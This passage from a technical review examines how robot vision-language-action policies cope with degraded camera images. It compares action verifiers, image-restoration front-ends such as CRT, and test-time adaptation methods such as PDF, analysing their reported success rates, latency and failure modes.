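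Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a much smaller verifier to predict, from the current images, the joint readings and a proposed chunk, whether the run will succeed. To get training data, they ran a frozen π0.5 policy 100 times on each task and labelled every executed chunk with the outcome of its run. The verifier reuses image features from π0.5 and has about 481,000 trainable parameters. The full version, HDH, also receives a summary of the images and actions from up to three earlier replans.

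HDH chooses between just two proposals. Over 600 runs on four LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 82.3 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent for π0.5 alone and 77.5 percent for a random choice between the two. Without the summary of earlier replans, its success rate was 80.3 percent. On three real tasks, HDH raised success from 44.7 to 67.3 percent. The median time per replan, including simulator time, rose from 681 to 718 milliseconds. When Hsieh and colleagues had GPT-6 choose between the proposals, the median was 7.4 seconds and success was no higher than with HDH.

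The method is fast but less general, because each task needs its own verifier and its own 100 practice runs. The history could help when a lens becomes dirty partway through a task, since the first few summaries would still include clean images. Hsieh and colleagues did not study this case.

### Shared bias and independent noise

Whether sampling can compensate for a bad image depends on how much error the proposals have in common. Along one direction, the error of proposal $k$ can be written as

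$$e_k = b + n_k$$

The bias $b$ is the same for every proposal because they all come from the same image. The noise $n_k$ comes from random sampling, differs between proposals, and has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $K$ proposals gives

$$\bar e = b + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\bar e^{\,2}] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Only the second part of the squared error shrinks as $K$ grows. In an invented example, the robot can grasp a bowl if its gripper is within 5 millimetres of the right position. The table compares a clean image with a blurred image that shifts every proposal 20 millimetres to the left. The typical error is the root mean squared error.

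| Bias (mm) | Noise, standard deviation (mm) | Typical error, one proposal (mm) | Typical error, average of eight (mm) | Chance that one proposal is within 5 mm (%) | Chance that at least one of eight is within 5 mm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 68 | over 99.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 20.6 | 20.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 15 | 25.0 | 20.7 | 11 | 61 |

On the clean image, averaging eight proposals removes nearly two thirds of the typical error. On the blurred image with the same noise, it removes only half a millimetre of a 20.6-millimetre error, and even averaging infinitely many proposals would leave an error of 20 millimetres.

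A majority vote on the gripper has the same limitation. If each of five samples has a 30 percent chance of closing the gripper too early, the majority is wrong 16 percent of the time, but if blur raises that chance to 70 percent, this rises to 84 percent. When the majority is wrong, RoboMonkey gives all 16 candidates the wrong gripper command, so its verifier cannot select a correct one.

Selecting one proposal can work better than averaging them all when the proposals vary enough. In the last row of the table, the average is still useless for grasping the bowl, but a perfect verifier would find a suitable proposal 61 percent of the time. Selection can also help when fog makes two bowls hard to distinguish and half the proposals go to each. Averaging would send the robot to the empty space between the bowls, but it could reach the right bowl if the selection were good.

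But the verifier also has to locate the bowl. If it receives the same blurred image and its estimate of the bowl's position is off by the same 20 millimetres, it gives the highest score to a proposal that misses by about 20 millimetres and rejects the few that would have worked. Selection then has much the same effect as averaging, removing noise but keeping the bias. A verifier can correct the bias only if its errors differ from the policy's, for instance because it was trained on blurred images or has a depth sensor, a clean second camera or a plan from before the corruption.

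The method PDF, described below, varies the errors in another way, by giving the policy several altered copies of the image and voting over the results.

### Why more samples often add little

Even with clean images, a fine-tuned VLA can propose nearly identical actions. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*, call this proposal contraction. Fine-tuning repeatedly pulls chunks that start from different random numbers towards the same demonstrated action, until the starting numbers hardly affect the result.

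A standard formula gives the number of independent measurements that would be as useful for averaging as $M$ correlated ones:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two measurements. In the bowl example, suppose the bias varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 20 millimetres, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. The correlation is then $400/425$, or 0.94, and eight proposals are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones. The correlation comes entirely from the image the proposals share, since the noise in each is independent.

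Zhao, Ye and colleagues apply the same expression to the geometric similarity of the proposed movements. They point out that this version measures redundancy rather than counting independent samples. For an ordinary flow-matching policy in RoboCasa, 16 proposals had a value of just 1.09. The table shows how little such a policy gained from having more proposals to choose from, and gives results for the team's modified training method, Action Dynamic Sampling (ADS).

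| Proposals | Ordinary training, perfect selector (%) | Ordinary training, RoboMonkey (%) | ADS, perfect selector (%) | ADS, RoboMonkey (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 55.9 | 55.1 | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| 8 | 57.6 | 55.5 | 63.0 | 57.9 |
| 16 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 64.2 | 58.1 |

If each proposal had an independent 54.9 percent chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 99.8 percent of the time, but the perfect selector succeeded only 57.6 percent of the time. So in most situations, the proposals either nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed. This could be because the proposals were similar or because some situations were much harder than others. Most failures were common to all the proposals, so no verifier could have prevented them by choosing a different one.

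Adding random noise is an easy way to vary the actions, but it also makes them worse. The strongest noise that Zhao, Ye and colleagues tried increased the average distance between proposals about fifteenfold and lowered the success rate without a verifier from 54.9 to 39.8 percent. RoboMonkey fits its Gaussian to the policy's own samples, which makes the noise less disruptive but also means that it adds little variety when those samples are almost identical.

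In the second half of training, ADS has the policy generate eight extra chunks from new random numbers at each step. It estimates how probable each chunk is under the policy, then adjusts the policy so that well-supported alternatives do not disappear. ADS adds no delay in use, but the developer must retrain the policy, and this takes more computation than ordinary training. An ordinary policy trained with the same total computation as ADS reached 56.9 percent with RoboMonkey and eight proposals, so more than half of the rise from 55.5 to 57.9 percent may come from the longer training.

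### Results on altered and degraded images

Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, tested proposals and a verifier on both LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. Their method combines eight chunks $A^{(i)}$ from SmolVLA into a weighted average:

$$\bar A = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i A^{(i)}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_{\max}}{0.3\,\sigma_s}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the verifier's score for chunk $i$, $s_{\max}$ is the highest score and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the eight scores. If the scores are spread like typical draws from a normal distribution, the highest-scoring chunk gets more than 80 percent of the weight, so the result is closer to selecting that chunk than to taking a plain average. The verifier was trained on recorded successful runs to predict which of two chunks is closer to the recorded actions.

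On the original LIBERO tasks, this raised the success rate of a partly trained SmolVLA from 54.1 to 76.4 percent and that of a better-trained version from 83.2 to 90.4 percent. On LIBERO-Plus, the better-trained version improved only from 20.9 to 25.6 percent. The method prevented 43 percent of the better-trained version's failures on the original tasks but only 6 percent on the altered ones. It recovered about 8 percent of the drop from 83.2 to 20.9 percent. Such a small gain would be expected if the alterations mainly cause errors that all proposals share. The verifier may also have become less accurate, because it was trained on unaltered scenes. The published LIBERO-Plus averages cover changes to the instruction and starting pose as well as the image.

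Hiratsuka and colleagues also used the selected actions to improve the policy. The robot attempts a task ten times with eight proposals per replan, and the program then trains a small set of added weights on the successful attempts. Afterwards, the partly trained SmolVLA succeeded in 70.6 percent of runs on the original tasks with a single proposal and no verifier, keeping about 74 percent of the gain. Returning to eight proposals raised the success rate to 82.3 percent.

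This update depends on the robot sometimes succeeding. In a subset of 140 LIBERO-Plus tasks, 66 had no successes in ten attempts, so the policy did not change for those tasks. Across the whole subset, the success rate with a single proposal still rose from 20.7 to 24.5 percent. Training on all attempts, including failures, raised it by only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A real robot would therefore need a reliable way to detect success, and a camera-based detector might fail on the same degraded images.

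Zhao, Ye and colleagues report sensor noise as a separate category in their LIBERO-Plus results. RoboMonkey succeeded in 77.8 percent of these runs with an ordinary policy and 81.6 percent with one trained by ADS. Zhao, Ye and colleagues warn that more varied proposals can hurt when noise makes the right action unclear, but these figures show no such loss. The breakdown by category omits the ordinary policy without a verifier, so it does not show whether RoboMonkey helped with sensor noise. Over all seven categories, the ordinary policy succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs without a verifier and 77.6 percent with RoboMonkey.

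The next table lists what each method can use besides the instruction and the current camera images, which are the same degraded images the policy receives.

| Method | Basis of the score | Other information about the scene | Tests on blurred, noisy or dark images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BID | Agreement with the previous plan and with other proposals | Previous plan | Yes |
| MG-Select | Influence of the instruction and joint readings | Joint readings | None reported |
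| V-GPS | Estimated value of the action | None | None reported |
| RoboMonkey | Closeness to demonstrated actions | None | Sensor noise in LIBERO-Plus, without a matching baseline |
| VeriSpace | Closeness to demonstrated actions | Depth map | None reported |
| Verify, Act, Distill | Closeness to recorded actions | None | LIBERO-Plus, all changes combined |
| HDH | Predicted success of the run | Joint readings, earlier images and actions | None reported |

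BID is thus the only one of these methods that has been compared directly with the frozen policy under visual corruption. In Lee, Seo and colleagues' work on adapting VLAs during execution, BID raised the average success rate from 43.9 to 46.0 percent with SmolVLA and from 58.7 to 63.1 percent with Nvidia's VLA GR00T N1.7. These gains of 2.1 and 4.4 points fit the expectation that sampling removes some noise and leaves most of the bias. The previous plan may also have contributed, since it gives BID some information from earlier images.

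BID took 33.7 times as long per replan as the frozen SmolVLA and 24.3 times as long as the frozen GR00T. At those ratios, a policy that normally needs 100 milliseconds would need 3.4 or 2.4 seconds to compute each half second of motion. The robot would spend most of its time standing still, and when it moved again, it would be acting on an image more than two seconds old.

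## Restoring the image before the policy sees it (2026)

When a bad image shifts every action proposal in the same direction, choosing among the proposals removes little of the error. Restoration instead corrects the image before the policy receives it. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (February 2026), Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues trained a front-end called the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT) to do this. CRT raised π0.5's success rate from 2 to 87 percent under one corruption, but it lowered the rate under another and made a smaller VLA less successful on clean images.

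### Training on damaged and clean frames

CRT learns from pairs of images, one clean and one damaged. To get the clean ones, Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues ran VLAs in simulation and kept one successful run of each task. Ten runs came from LIBERO's Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, and 50 from Meta-World, another set of simulated manipulation tasks. A program then damaged the recorded frames in five ways:

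- a black square in the centre of the image
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 in every pixel
- black horizontal lines over 50 percent of the image
- black horizontal lines over 20 percent of the image
- semi-transparent, blurred spots that imitate water drops on the lens

Because the program starts from the clean frame, the two images in a pair match pixel for pixel. LIBERO-10 had 27,310 pairs and Meta-World had 21,350, and each benchmark got its own CRT. Training took about 32 hours for LIBERO-10 and 71 hours for Meta-World on one graphics card, and the VLAs' weights did not change.

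Training involves two networks. The generator $G$ receives a damaged image $x'$ and outputs an estimate $\hat x = G(x')$ of the clean image $x$. It is a transformer, so it can use the whole image to estimate each patch. The discriminator $D$ receives either a clean image or a restored one and learns to tell which it is. The generator minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$L = 10\,L_{1} + 1\,L_{\text{SSIM}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

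The first term is the average absolute difference between the pixels of $\hat x$ and $x$. It preserves colours and large shapes, but minimising it alone tends to blur edges.

The second term is $1 - \text{SSIM}(x, \hat x)$. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,\hat x) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat x}+c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat x}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat x}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat x}^2+c_2)}$$

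Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of brightness in a window, $\sigma_{x\hat x}$ is the covariance between the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The index is 1 when the windows are identical. It falls when the restored window has the wrong brightness or contrast, or when its light and dark parts are in the wrong places.

The third term, the adversarial loss, is small when the discriminator classifies the restored image as real. This loss rewards sharp edges and realistic texture.

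In an invented example, the average pixel difference is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, SSIM is 0.90, and the discriminator gives the restored image a 50 percent chance of being real. The pixel term then adds 0.30 to the total, the SSIM term adds 0.10, and the adversarial term, in its usual form $-\log D(\hat x)$, adds about 0.03. The adversarial term's low weight limits how far the generator can depart from the clean frame to produce a more realistic image.

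All three terms compare images, and none depends on the policy's actions, so an error of a given size counts about the same on the wall as on the handle the robot has to grasp.

### Recoveries and losses

The table shows the frozen policy's success rates with and without CRT. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues tested π0.5 only on LIBERO-10 because they had no version fine-tuned for Meta-World.

| Image | π0.5, LIBERO-10: frozen (%) | With CRT (%) | SmolVLA, LIBERO-10: frozen (%) | With CRT (%) | SmolVLA, Meta-World: frozen (%) | With CRT (%) |
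|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 | 58 | 47 |
| Central square | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 | 33 | 40.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 | 27.6 | 34.6 |
| Lines, 50 percent | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 | 20.6 | 32.2 |
| Lines, 20 percent | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 41.4 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 | 40 | 43.3 |

For π0.5, CRT recovered 96 to 97 percent of the success lost to lines and to the central square, and 86 percent of that lost to water drops. Lines are relatively easy to restore because a missing row of pixels usually has intact rows nearby.

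Under Gaussian noise, π0.5's success rate was 87 percent without CRT and 79 percent with it. The paper's text nevertheless describes this result as a "similar recovery" to the one for water drops. Its conclusion also states that π0.5 stays within 1 to 3 percent of the clean rate even under heavy corruption, which the noise result contradicts. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 runs per condition. If so, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the drop could be chance, but there is no sign of a recovery.

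There was also little to recover, since the frozen π0.5 lost only 3 points to noise. Because noise changes every pixel, CRT has to redraw the whole image and can introduce small errors anywhere. These errors evidently hurt π0.5's performance more than the original noise did.

SmolVLA gained much less from CRT. On LIBERO-10, CRT lowered SmolVLA's success rate with the central square and with noise, but raised it by 3 to 14 percentage points with the other corruptions. On Meta-World, CRT helped with all five corruptions but recovered only 19 to 56 percent of the success rate lost to them.

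Both policies used the same CRT on LIBERO-10. π0.5 succeeded in 89 percent of runs when clean images passed through CRT, so the output must have contained nearly everything π0.5 needed. SmolVLA's success rate dropped from 43 to 33 percent. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that smaller VLAs are less tolerant of the slight changes left by reconstruction. The two policies also differ in training, so size may not be the only reason.

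The tests used the same five corruptions as the training, so they do not show how CRT would handle motion blur, fog or a dark room.

### Clean cost

On Meta-World, turning CRT on lowered SmolVLA's success rate on clean images by 11 points. The rates there are consistent with 500 runs per condition. That would give the difference a standard error of about 3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 10-point drop on LIBERO-10 is less certain on its own because its standard error is about 7 points.

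Whether CRT should always be on depends on how often images are corrupted. The next table applies the earlier break-even calculation to CRT's average gain over the five corruptions.

| Policy and tasks | Clean cost (points) | Average gain under corruption (points) | Corrupted runs needed to break even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 1 | 29.4 | 3 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | 10 | 1.4 | 88 |
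| SmolVLA, Meta-World | 11 | 10.2 | 52 |

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues argue that the gains under corruption clearly outweigh SmolVLA's loss on clean images. On these figures, that holds only if the robot's camera is damaged more than half the time. For future work, they propose running CRT only when a detector finds a corruption. With a perfect detector, SmolVLA would keep the 10 or 11 points it now loses on clean images.

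CRT takes 10 to 50 milliseconds and uses about 1 gigabyte of graphics memory. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues call this negligible compared with VLAs that need hundreds of milliseconds. For π0, which can replan in 73 milliseconds, CRT would add 14 to 68 percent to the replanning time. A robot that replans every half second still has time for this if CRT runs only on the images the policy uses. But their set-up runs CRT on every camera frame, and at 20 frames per second, a 50-millisecond run would take up all the time between frames.

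### What lies behind the black square

A black square removes a whole region of the image, whereas noise or thin lines leave some information about every part of the scene. CRT has to fill in the missing pixels from the rest of the image and what it learned in training, but π0.5's success rate still rose from 65 to 89 percent.

The training frames may explain much of this. They came from successful runs of the same ten tasks used in the test, and the objects in a LIBERO task start in nearly the same places every time. If a pot always stands left of the stove, CRT can learn to paint a pot there whenever the rest of that kitchen is in view, and the painted pot will usually be close to the real one. The experiment does not show what happens if the pot is moved ten centimetres within the hidden area or replaced with a pan.

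In such a case, the restored image could do more harm than the black square. A policy can respond to a visible gap by relying on its wrist camera, as some policies evidently did when Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera. A convincing picture of a pot in the wrong place has no visible fault that would lead the policy to rely less on the outside camera.

The square can also hide the gripper. CRT receives no joint readings, so it must then estimate the gripper's position from the visible part of the arm. It may also have to infer whether a grasp has worked. Since all the training runs were successful, they probably contained few frames of a gripper lifting away empty. CRT might therefore paint the pot between the fingers when the real one is still on the stove, and the policy would move an empty gripper to the destination. This is a conjecture, but the published success rates cannot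 rule it out because every test used familiar tasks.

CRT also does not use earlier frames. If the square appeared halfway through a run, the last clean image would show what had been behind it. As long as nothing had moved, that image would be better evidence than what CRT learned from the training scenes.

### Evidence on invented detail

Image restoration researchers call realistic but false content a hallucination. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the damaged image, so a program can detect it by damaging the restored image in the same way and checking whether the two match. An extrinsic hallucination passes this check but is still false.

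Any mistake CRT makes inside the square is of the second type. Covering the restored image with the same square reproduces the input whether CRT has painted a pot, a pan or an empty table, so no check on that image alone can find the mistake. *Utilizing Inpainting for Keypoint Detection for Vision-Based Control of Robotic Manipulators* (2026) likewise notes that a hidden region can have several plausible fills, and that results depend heavily on the region's shape and size.

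A restoration model can respond to this ambiguity by averaging the possibilities or by choosing one of them. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved that greater realism has a price. In a simple version of their argument, $X$ is an unknown value, such as the brightness of a hidden pixel, and $Y$ is the visible part of the image. Given $Y$, the value still varies with variance $v$. The best single guess is the mean of the possible values, and its error has variance $v$. But restored values that are always the mean vary too little to look like real ones. To make them look real, the model has to add random variation $Z$ with the same variance:

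$$\hat X = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Y] + Z, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat X - X \mid Y) = v + v = 2v$$

The added variation is unrelated to the true image, so the error variance doubles. Cohen and colleagues proved that a perfectly realistic restoration has at least twice the unavoidable uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by entropy power, which equals the variance for a normally distributed value.

Both ends of this trade-off have drawbacks for a robot. If a pot could be in several places, the average of the possible images shows a faint smear across all those places, which the policy never saw in training. A realistic image shows a sharp pot in one place, which may be the wrong one. CRT's training weights agreement with the clean frame more heavily than realism, but the discriminator still discourages smears.

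Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, counted how often image generators add objects that the visible surroundings do not support. They used 2,000 photographs with 20 to 80 percent of each hidden. Human judges found 274 cases with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 27 with the newer generator FLUX. Guiding FLUX with a second model that predicts an average of the possible fills reduced the number to 5. The count covers only added objects, not missing ones. If a bowl is completely hidden, a method that avoids unsupported objects will tend to paint an empty table, and the policy will not see the bowl the robot is meant to pick up.

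The usual measures of image quality are poor at detecting such errors. In examples from industrial inspection and brain scans, Kim and colleagues found that three common measures, including SSIM, gave higher scores to images with invented structures than to slightly blurred but correct ones. *Hallucination Score* (2025) reports similar failures for models that enlarge low-resolution photographs.

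In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They had 200 people compare 540 enlarged photographs with the originals and rate how much content was false or missing. These ratings had a correlation of 0.01 with SSIM and 0.16 with PSNR, a measure based on squared pixel differences. A model that Ryou and colleagues trained to predict hallucinations reached 0.66.

Two of CRT's three training terms, pixel difference and SSIM, are measures of this kind. A restored frame that matches the clean one almost everywhere can have a low loss even if a small object is missing. The studies did not involve robots, and enlarging a photograph differs from filling a black square, so they do not provide an error rate for CRT. But they suggest that CRT's success rates on familiar tasks, or a high SSIM, would be weak evidence that it paints the right object in a new scene.

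### LIBERO-MAX's untrained filter and its gate

A simpler restorer can avoid learned content altogether. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested one as part of LIBERO-MAX, the benchmark that introduces a change partway through a task. Their front-end uses two standard image-processing operations and needs no training. At each replan, it handles the outside and wrist images separately:

1. It looks for black patches, defined as connected areas where all three colour values are at most 2 out of 255. A patch must cover at least 0.2 percent of the image, measure at least 8 pixels on each side, and fill at least 85 percent of the rectangle around it. If the patches together cover more than 30 percent of the image, the program discards this mask.
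2. It estimates the noise outside the patches from fine variations in the green channel.
3. The gate switches restoration on if the estimated noise is at least 12 on the 0–255 scale or the patches cover at least 3.5 percent of the image. Otherwise, the image passes through unchanged.
4. Telea inpainting fills the patches from the edges inwards, using known pixels within a radius of 3 pixels.
5. A bilateral filter reduces the noise by averaging each pixel with its neighbours.

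The always-on version omits the third step and restores every image.

An ordinary average would blur the edges of objects. The bilateral filter avoids this by giving less weight to neighbours with a different colour. For a grey image, the weight of a neighbour at distance $d$ with a brightness difference of $\Delta$ is

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\cdot 2^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\cdot 45^2}\right)$$

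where 2 pixels and 45 brightness levels are the scales Zhang and colleagues chose. An adjacent pixel that differs by 20 levels, probably because of noise, has a weight of 0.80. One that differs by 150 levels, probably because it lies across an edge, has a weight of 0.003.

Zhang and colleagues tested only one policy, X-VLA, on 300 cases in which sensor noise begins midway. In half the cases, the noise had a standard deviation of 24 and black patches covered 8 percent of the image. In the other half, these figures were 36 and 16 percent. The researchers also ran each version of the front-end on the same cases without the noise and patches.

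| Version | Base success (%) | Dynamic success (%) | Processing time, Base (ms) | Processing time, Dynamic (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 66.7 | 40.7 | – | – |
| Always on | 68.3 | 47.3 | 14.6 | 48.9 |
| Gated | 67.0 | 47.7 | 9.1 | 48.8 |

The gated version raised Dynamic success by 7.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.0 to 11.3) and recovered about 27 percent of the loss. The improvement was similar at both strengths, from 53.3 to 60.7 percent with the weaker corruption and from 28.0 to 34.7 percent with the stronger one. Restoration turned 33 failures into successes, but 12 runs that had succeeded without it failed.

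CRT recovered a much larger share of π0.5's losses, but the policies and corruptions were different, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods. The methods differ more clearly in how they can fail. Telea inpainting fills the hole by extending the surrounding colours, so it cannot generate a pot from learned examples. If the patch hides the pot, it usually fills the area with something like the tabletop. This removes an unfamiliar black shape but doesn't restore the target, which may be one reason for the modest gain.

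### What the gate saved

In the Base runs, the gate switched restoration on for 1.43 percent of queries and passed the rest to the policy with their images unchanged. Some of these activations may have been correct, since cases taken from LIBERO-Plus can already contain visual noise.

The gate did not measurably improve success over the always-on filter, because the always-on filter did not measurably reduce success on clean images. Its Base success was 1.7 points higher than without restoration, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to +4.0. The gate did save about 5.5 milliseconds per query. Most of the remaining 9.1 milliseconds was spent measuring image quality, which the gate has to do even when the image is not degraded.

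A gate could prevent a far larger loss with CRT and SmolVLA, where always-on restoration lowers performance by 10 or 11 points. Nobody has yet reported that combination, and the LIBERO-MAX gate would probably not suit all of CRT's corruptions. It should detect heavy noise and a moderately sized black square, but it would probably miss water drops, which are neither black nor noisy. Blur would be even harder to detect because it removes fine variation, which lowers the noise estimate. In a very dark room, black areas could cover more than 30 percent of the image, and the program would discard its mask.

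The gate could also switch restoration on when the camera is working, because it cannot distinguish a failed part of the sensor from a real black rectangular object. A dark tray covering 4 percent of the image could trigger it, and the inpainting would then paint over the tray. Such confusion may be rare in simulation, where the same researchers define the damage and the detector. The thresholds of 12 and 3.5 percent were also well below even the weaker test corruption, so detection was easy and the gate switched on at every query made after the noise began.

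### Predicting whether restoration will help

Even a perfect detector of bad images would sometimes switch on CRT when the policy does better without it. With Gaussian noise, for example, CRT lowers π0.5's success rate from 87 to 79 percent. The gate therefore needs an estimate of how much the corruption affects this policy in this situation.

Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, trained a model to estimate this. For corruption $k$, it predicts

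$$\Delta_k = r(c) - r(c \text{ without } k)$$

where $c$ is the set of corruptions present and $r$ is the probability that the run will fail. A frozen vision model, SigLIP, first converts the image into features. Two small networks then produce one vector for the scene and another for the corruptions, with a separate block for each type. Setting a block to zero stands for removing that corruption. The program predicts the risk of failure with and without the block and takes the difference, so it never needs a clean version of the image.

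Sobolewski and colleagues ran a version of π0.5 on a real Franka arm about 25 times per condition. The task was to put a cube in a bowl. The table compares the measured reduction in failures with their model's estimate. The last column gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score for each corruption, rescaled to the same range. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these scores after receiving example images of successful and failed runs.

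| Change | Measured reduction in failure rate (points) | Model's estimate (points) | GPT-5.6 Sol's score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Fog | 56 | 56 | 70 |
| Blur | 24 | 27 | 45 |
| Distractor object | 4 | 3 | 35 |

All four changes are easy to detect, but correcting the darkness would prevent nearly every failure, while removing the distractor would prevent hardly any. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the four changes correctly but greatly overestimated the distractor's effect. In simulation, the trained model detected corruptions with more than 99 percent accuracy. Its estimates for single corruptions were off by an average of 10 points for OpenVLA and 2 points for π0.5.

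Combined corruptions complicate the decision further. When OpenVLA faced both altered lighting and a moved camera, the estimated drop in failure rate was 4 points from correcting the lighting alone, 19 from correcting the viewpoint alone, and 86 from correcting both, close to the measured 85. A front-end that restored the lighting perfectly would therefore seem almost useless unless the viewpoint was also corrected.

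This kind of model could replace a fixed noise threshold, but it needs labelled successes and failures for each policy and covers only the corruptions in its training data. The feature-change gate of Lee, Seo and colleagues, described below, needs no such labels. Sobolewski and colleagues estimate the benefit of removing a corruption completely, whereas a real restorer leaves errors of its own. For π0.5 under Gaussian noise, removing the noise completely would have gained 3 points, but CRT lost 8. A gate for CRT would therefore have to learn from runs with CRT switched on.

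## Updating the policy from feedback, predicted images or a proxy task (2026)

A restorer such as CRT is meant to make degraded images resemble those the policy was trained on. The alternative is to update the policy to work with the degraded images. There are no demonstrated actions to learn from during deployment, so the update needs another learning signal, a quantity that the robot can measure and the program can improve.

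Tent used the network's confidence as the signal for updating it, and PAD used the action the robot had just taken. Three methods from spring 2026 respectively use the outcome of the task, the image the camera records a moment later, and the position of the robot's gripper. The outcome is known only after the attempt, and the later image comes from the same possibly faulty camera.

### PDF: voting and delayed feedback

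Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models*, started from a fault they call trajectory overfitting. When OpenVLA failed to grasp a bowl, it sometimes carried on to the plate with an empty gripper, and it moved in much the same way when they masked the bowl in the image. Slightly altering the image could restore the right behaviour. Their method, PDF (April 2026), has the policy vote over several altered copies of each image. It also adds a small trainable module, the perturbation head, which corrects the scores of the action tokens. At each step:

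1. The program takes the entropy of the policy's prediction, the quantity Tent minimises, and divides it by its largest possible value, $\log K$ for $K$ possible tokens. The result is the uncertainty $U$, between 0 and 1.
2. The program makes $N = N_{\max} U$ altered copies of the image, with $N_{\max} = 3$.
3. For the original and each copy, it adds the perturbation head's correction to the policy's scores: $\tilde z = h_\phi(f) + \lambda h_\theta(f)$. Here $f$ stands for the policy's internal features, $h_\phi$ is its frozen output layer and $h_\theta$ is the perturbation head.
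4. The versions vote separately on each number of the action, and the robot executes the result.

When the attempt ends, the program receives feedback $r$, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then updates only the perturbation head, with the loss

$$L = -(r-b)\log \tilde\pi(a) + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathbb{1}[r>b]\;\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the frozen policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the corrected one and $b$ is a baseline. (The formula printed in the paper has $\pi$ in the first term, which could not train the head. The version here follows the paper's description.) The first term makes the chosen actions more likely after a good attempt and less likely after a bad one. The second applies only after good attempts and keeps the corrected policy near the original. All actions in an attempt share one value of $r$, so a failed grasp also counts against the correct movements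 before it. Only repeated attempts can separate the two.

The budget rule gives the policy few extra views. OpenVLA has 256 tokens per action dimension. If it splits its probability evenly between two of them, $U$ is $\log 2/\log 256$, or one eighth. The formula then gives 0.4 copies, so whether the policy gets a second view depends on the rounding. If blur makes the policy confidently wrong, it gets no second view.

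The table shows success rates on LIBERO for the complete method and for each half alone.

| Suite | OpenVLA (%) | Voting only (%) | Perturbation head only (%) | PDF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85 | 80 | 86 | 89 |
| Object | 62 | 50 | 67 | 72 |
| Goal | 81 | 77 | 81 | 85 |
| Long | 56 | 56 | 57 | 59 |
| Average | 71 | 66 | 73 | 76 |

Zang and colleagues report a 7.4-point gain for PDF on LIBERO in their main comparison, where OpenVLA averaged 69 percent and PDF 77. In the table, OpenVLA did slightly better and the gain is about 5 points, which is still well beyond chance with 2,000 runs per version. Voting alone made the policy worse, lowering success on one Object task from 50 to 10 percent. It helped only when combined with the learned correction. Even then the evidence is mixed, because in a separate test performance generally fell as the maximum number of copies rose from 0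 to 4.

The second test used 57 Atari games and a policy called Jat. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, PDF raised the average by 10.3 points, from 97 to 107. Four games (Boxing, Time Pilot, Atlantis and Assault) account for about a third of the gain.

The only degraded images in these tests were the copies PDF makes itself, so the results are weak evidence about blur or fog. A robot with a bad camera could still get a learning signal, because a person or a scale under the plate could report success. But the feedback comes too late to help with the attempt in which the lens gets dirty, and the policies in the experiments trained for 50 episodes before evaluation.

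Zang and colleagues describe PDF as efficient enough to run in real time but report no timings. With three copies, each action takes four passes through the policy. A policy that needs 100 milliseconds per pass would take 400 milliseconds per action if the passes ran one after another, and less if the computer processed the copies together.

### T3VF: checking a predicted image against the real one

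Some VLAs first predict what the camera will show a few steps later and then choose actions that fit the prediction. They are known as visual foresight VLAs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that such a model gets a free check on every prediction, because the real image soon follows. Their method, T3VF (May 2026), collects pairs of predicted and observed images during the attempt. After every $B$ pairs, it takes one gradient step on

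$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum L_{\text{img}}\left(\hat o_{t+n},\, o_{t+n}\right)$$

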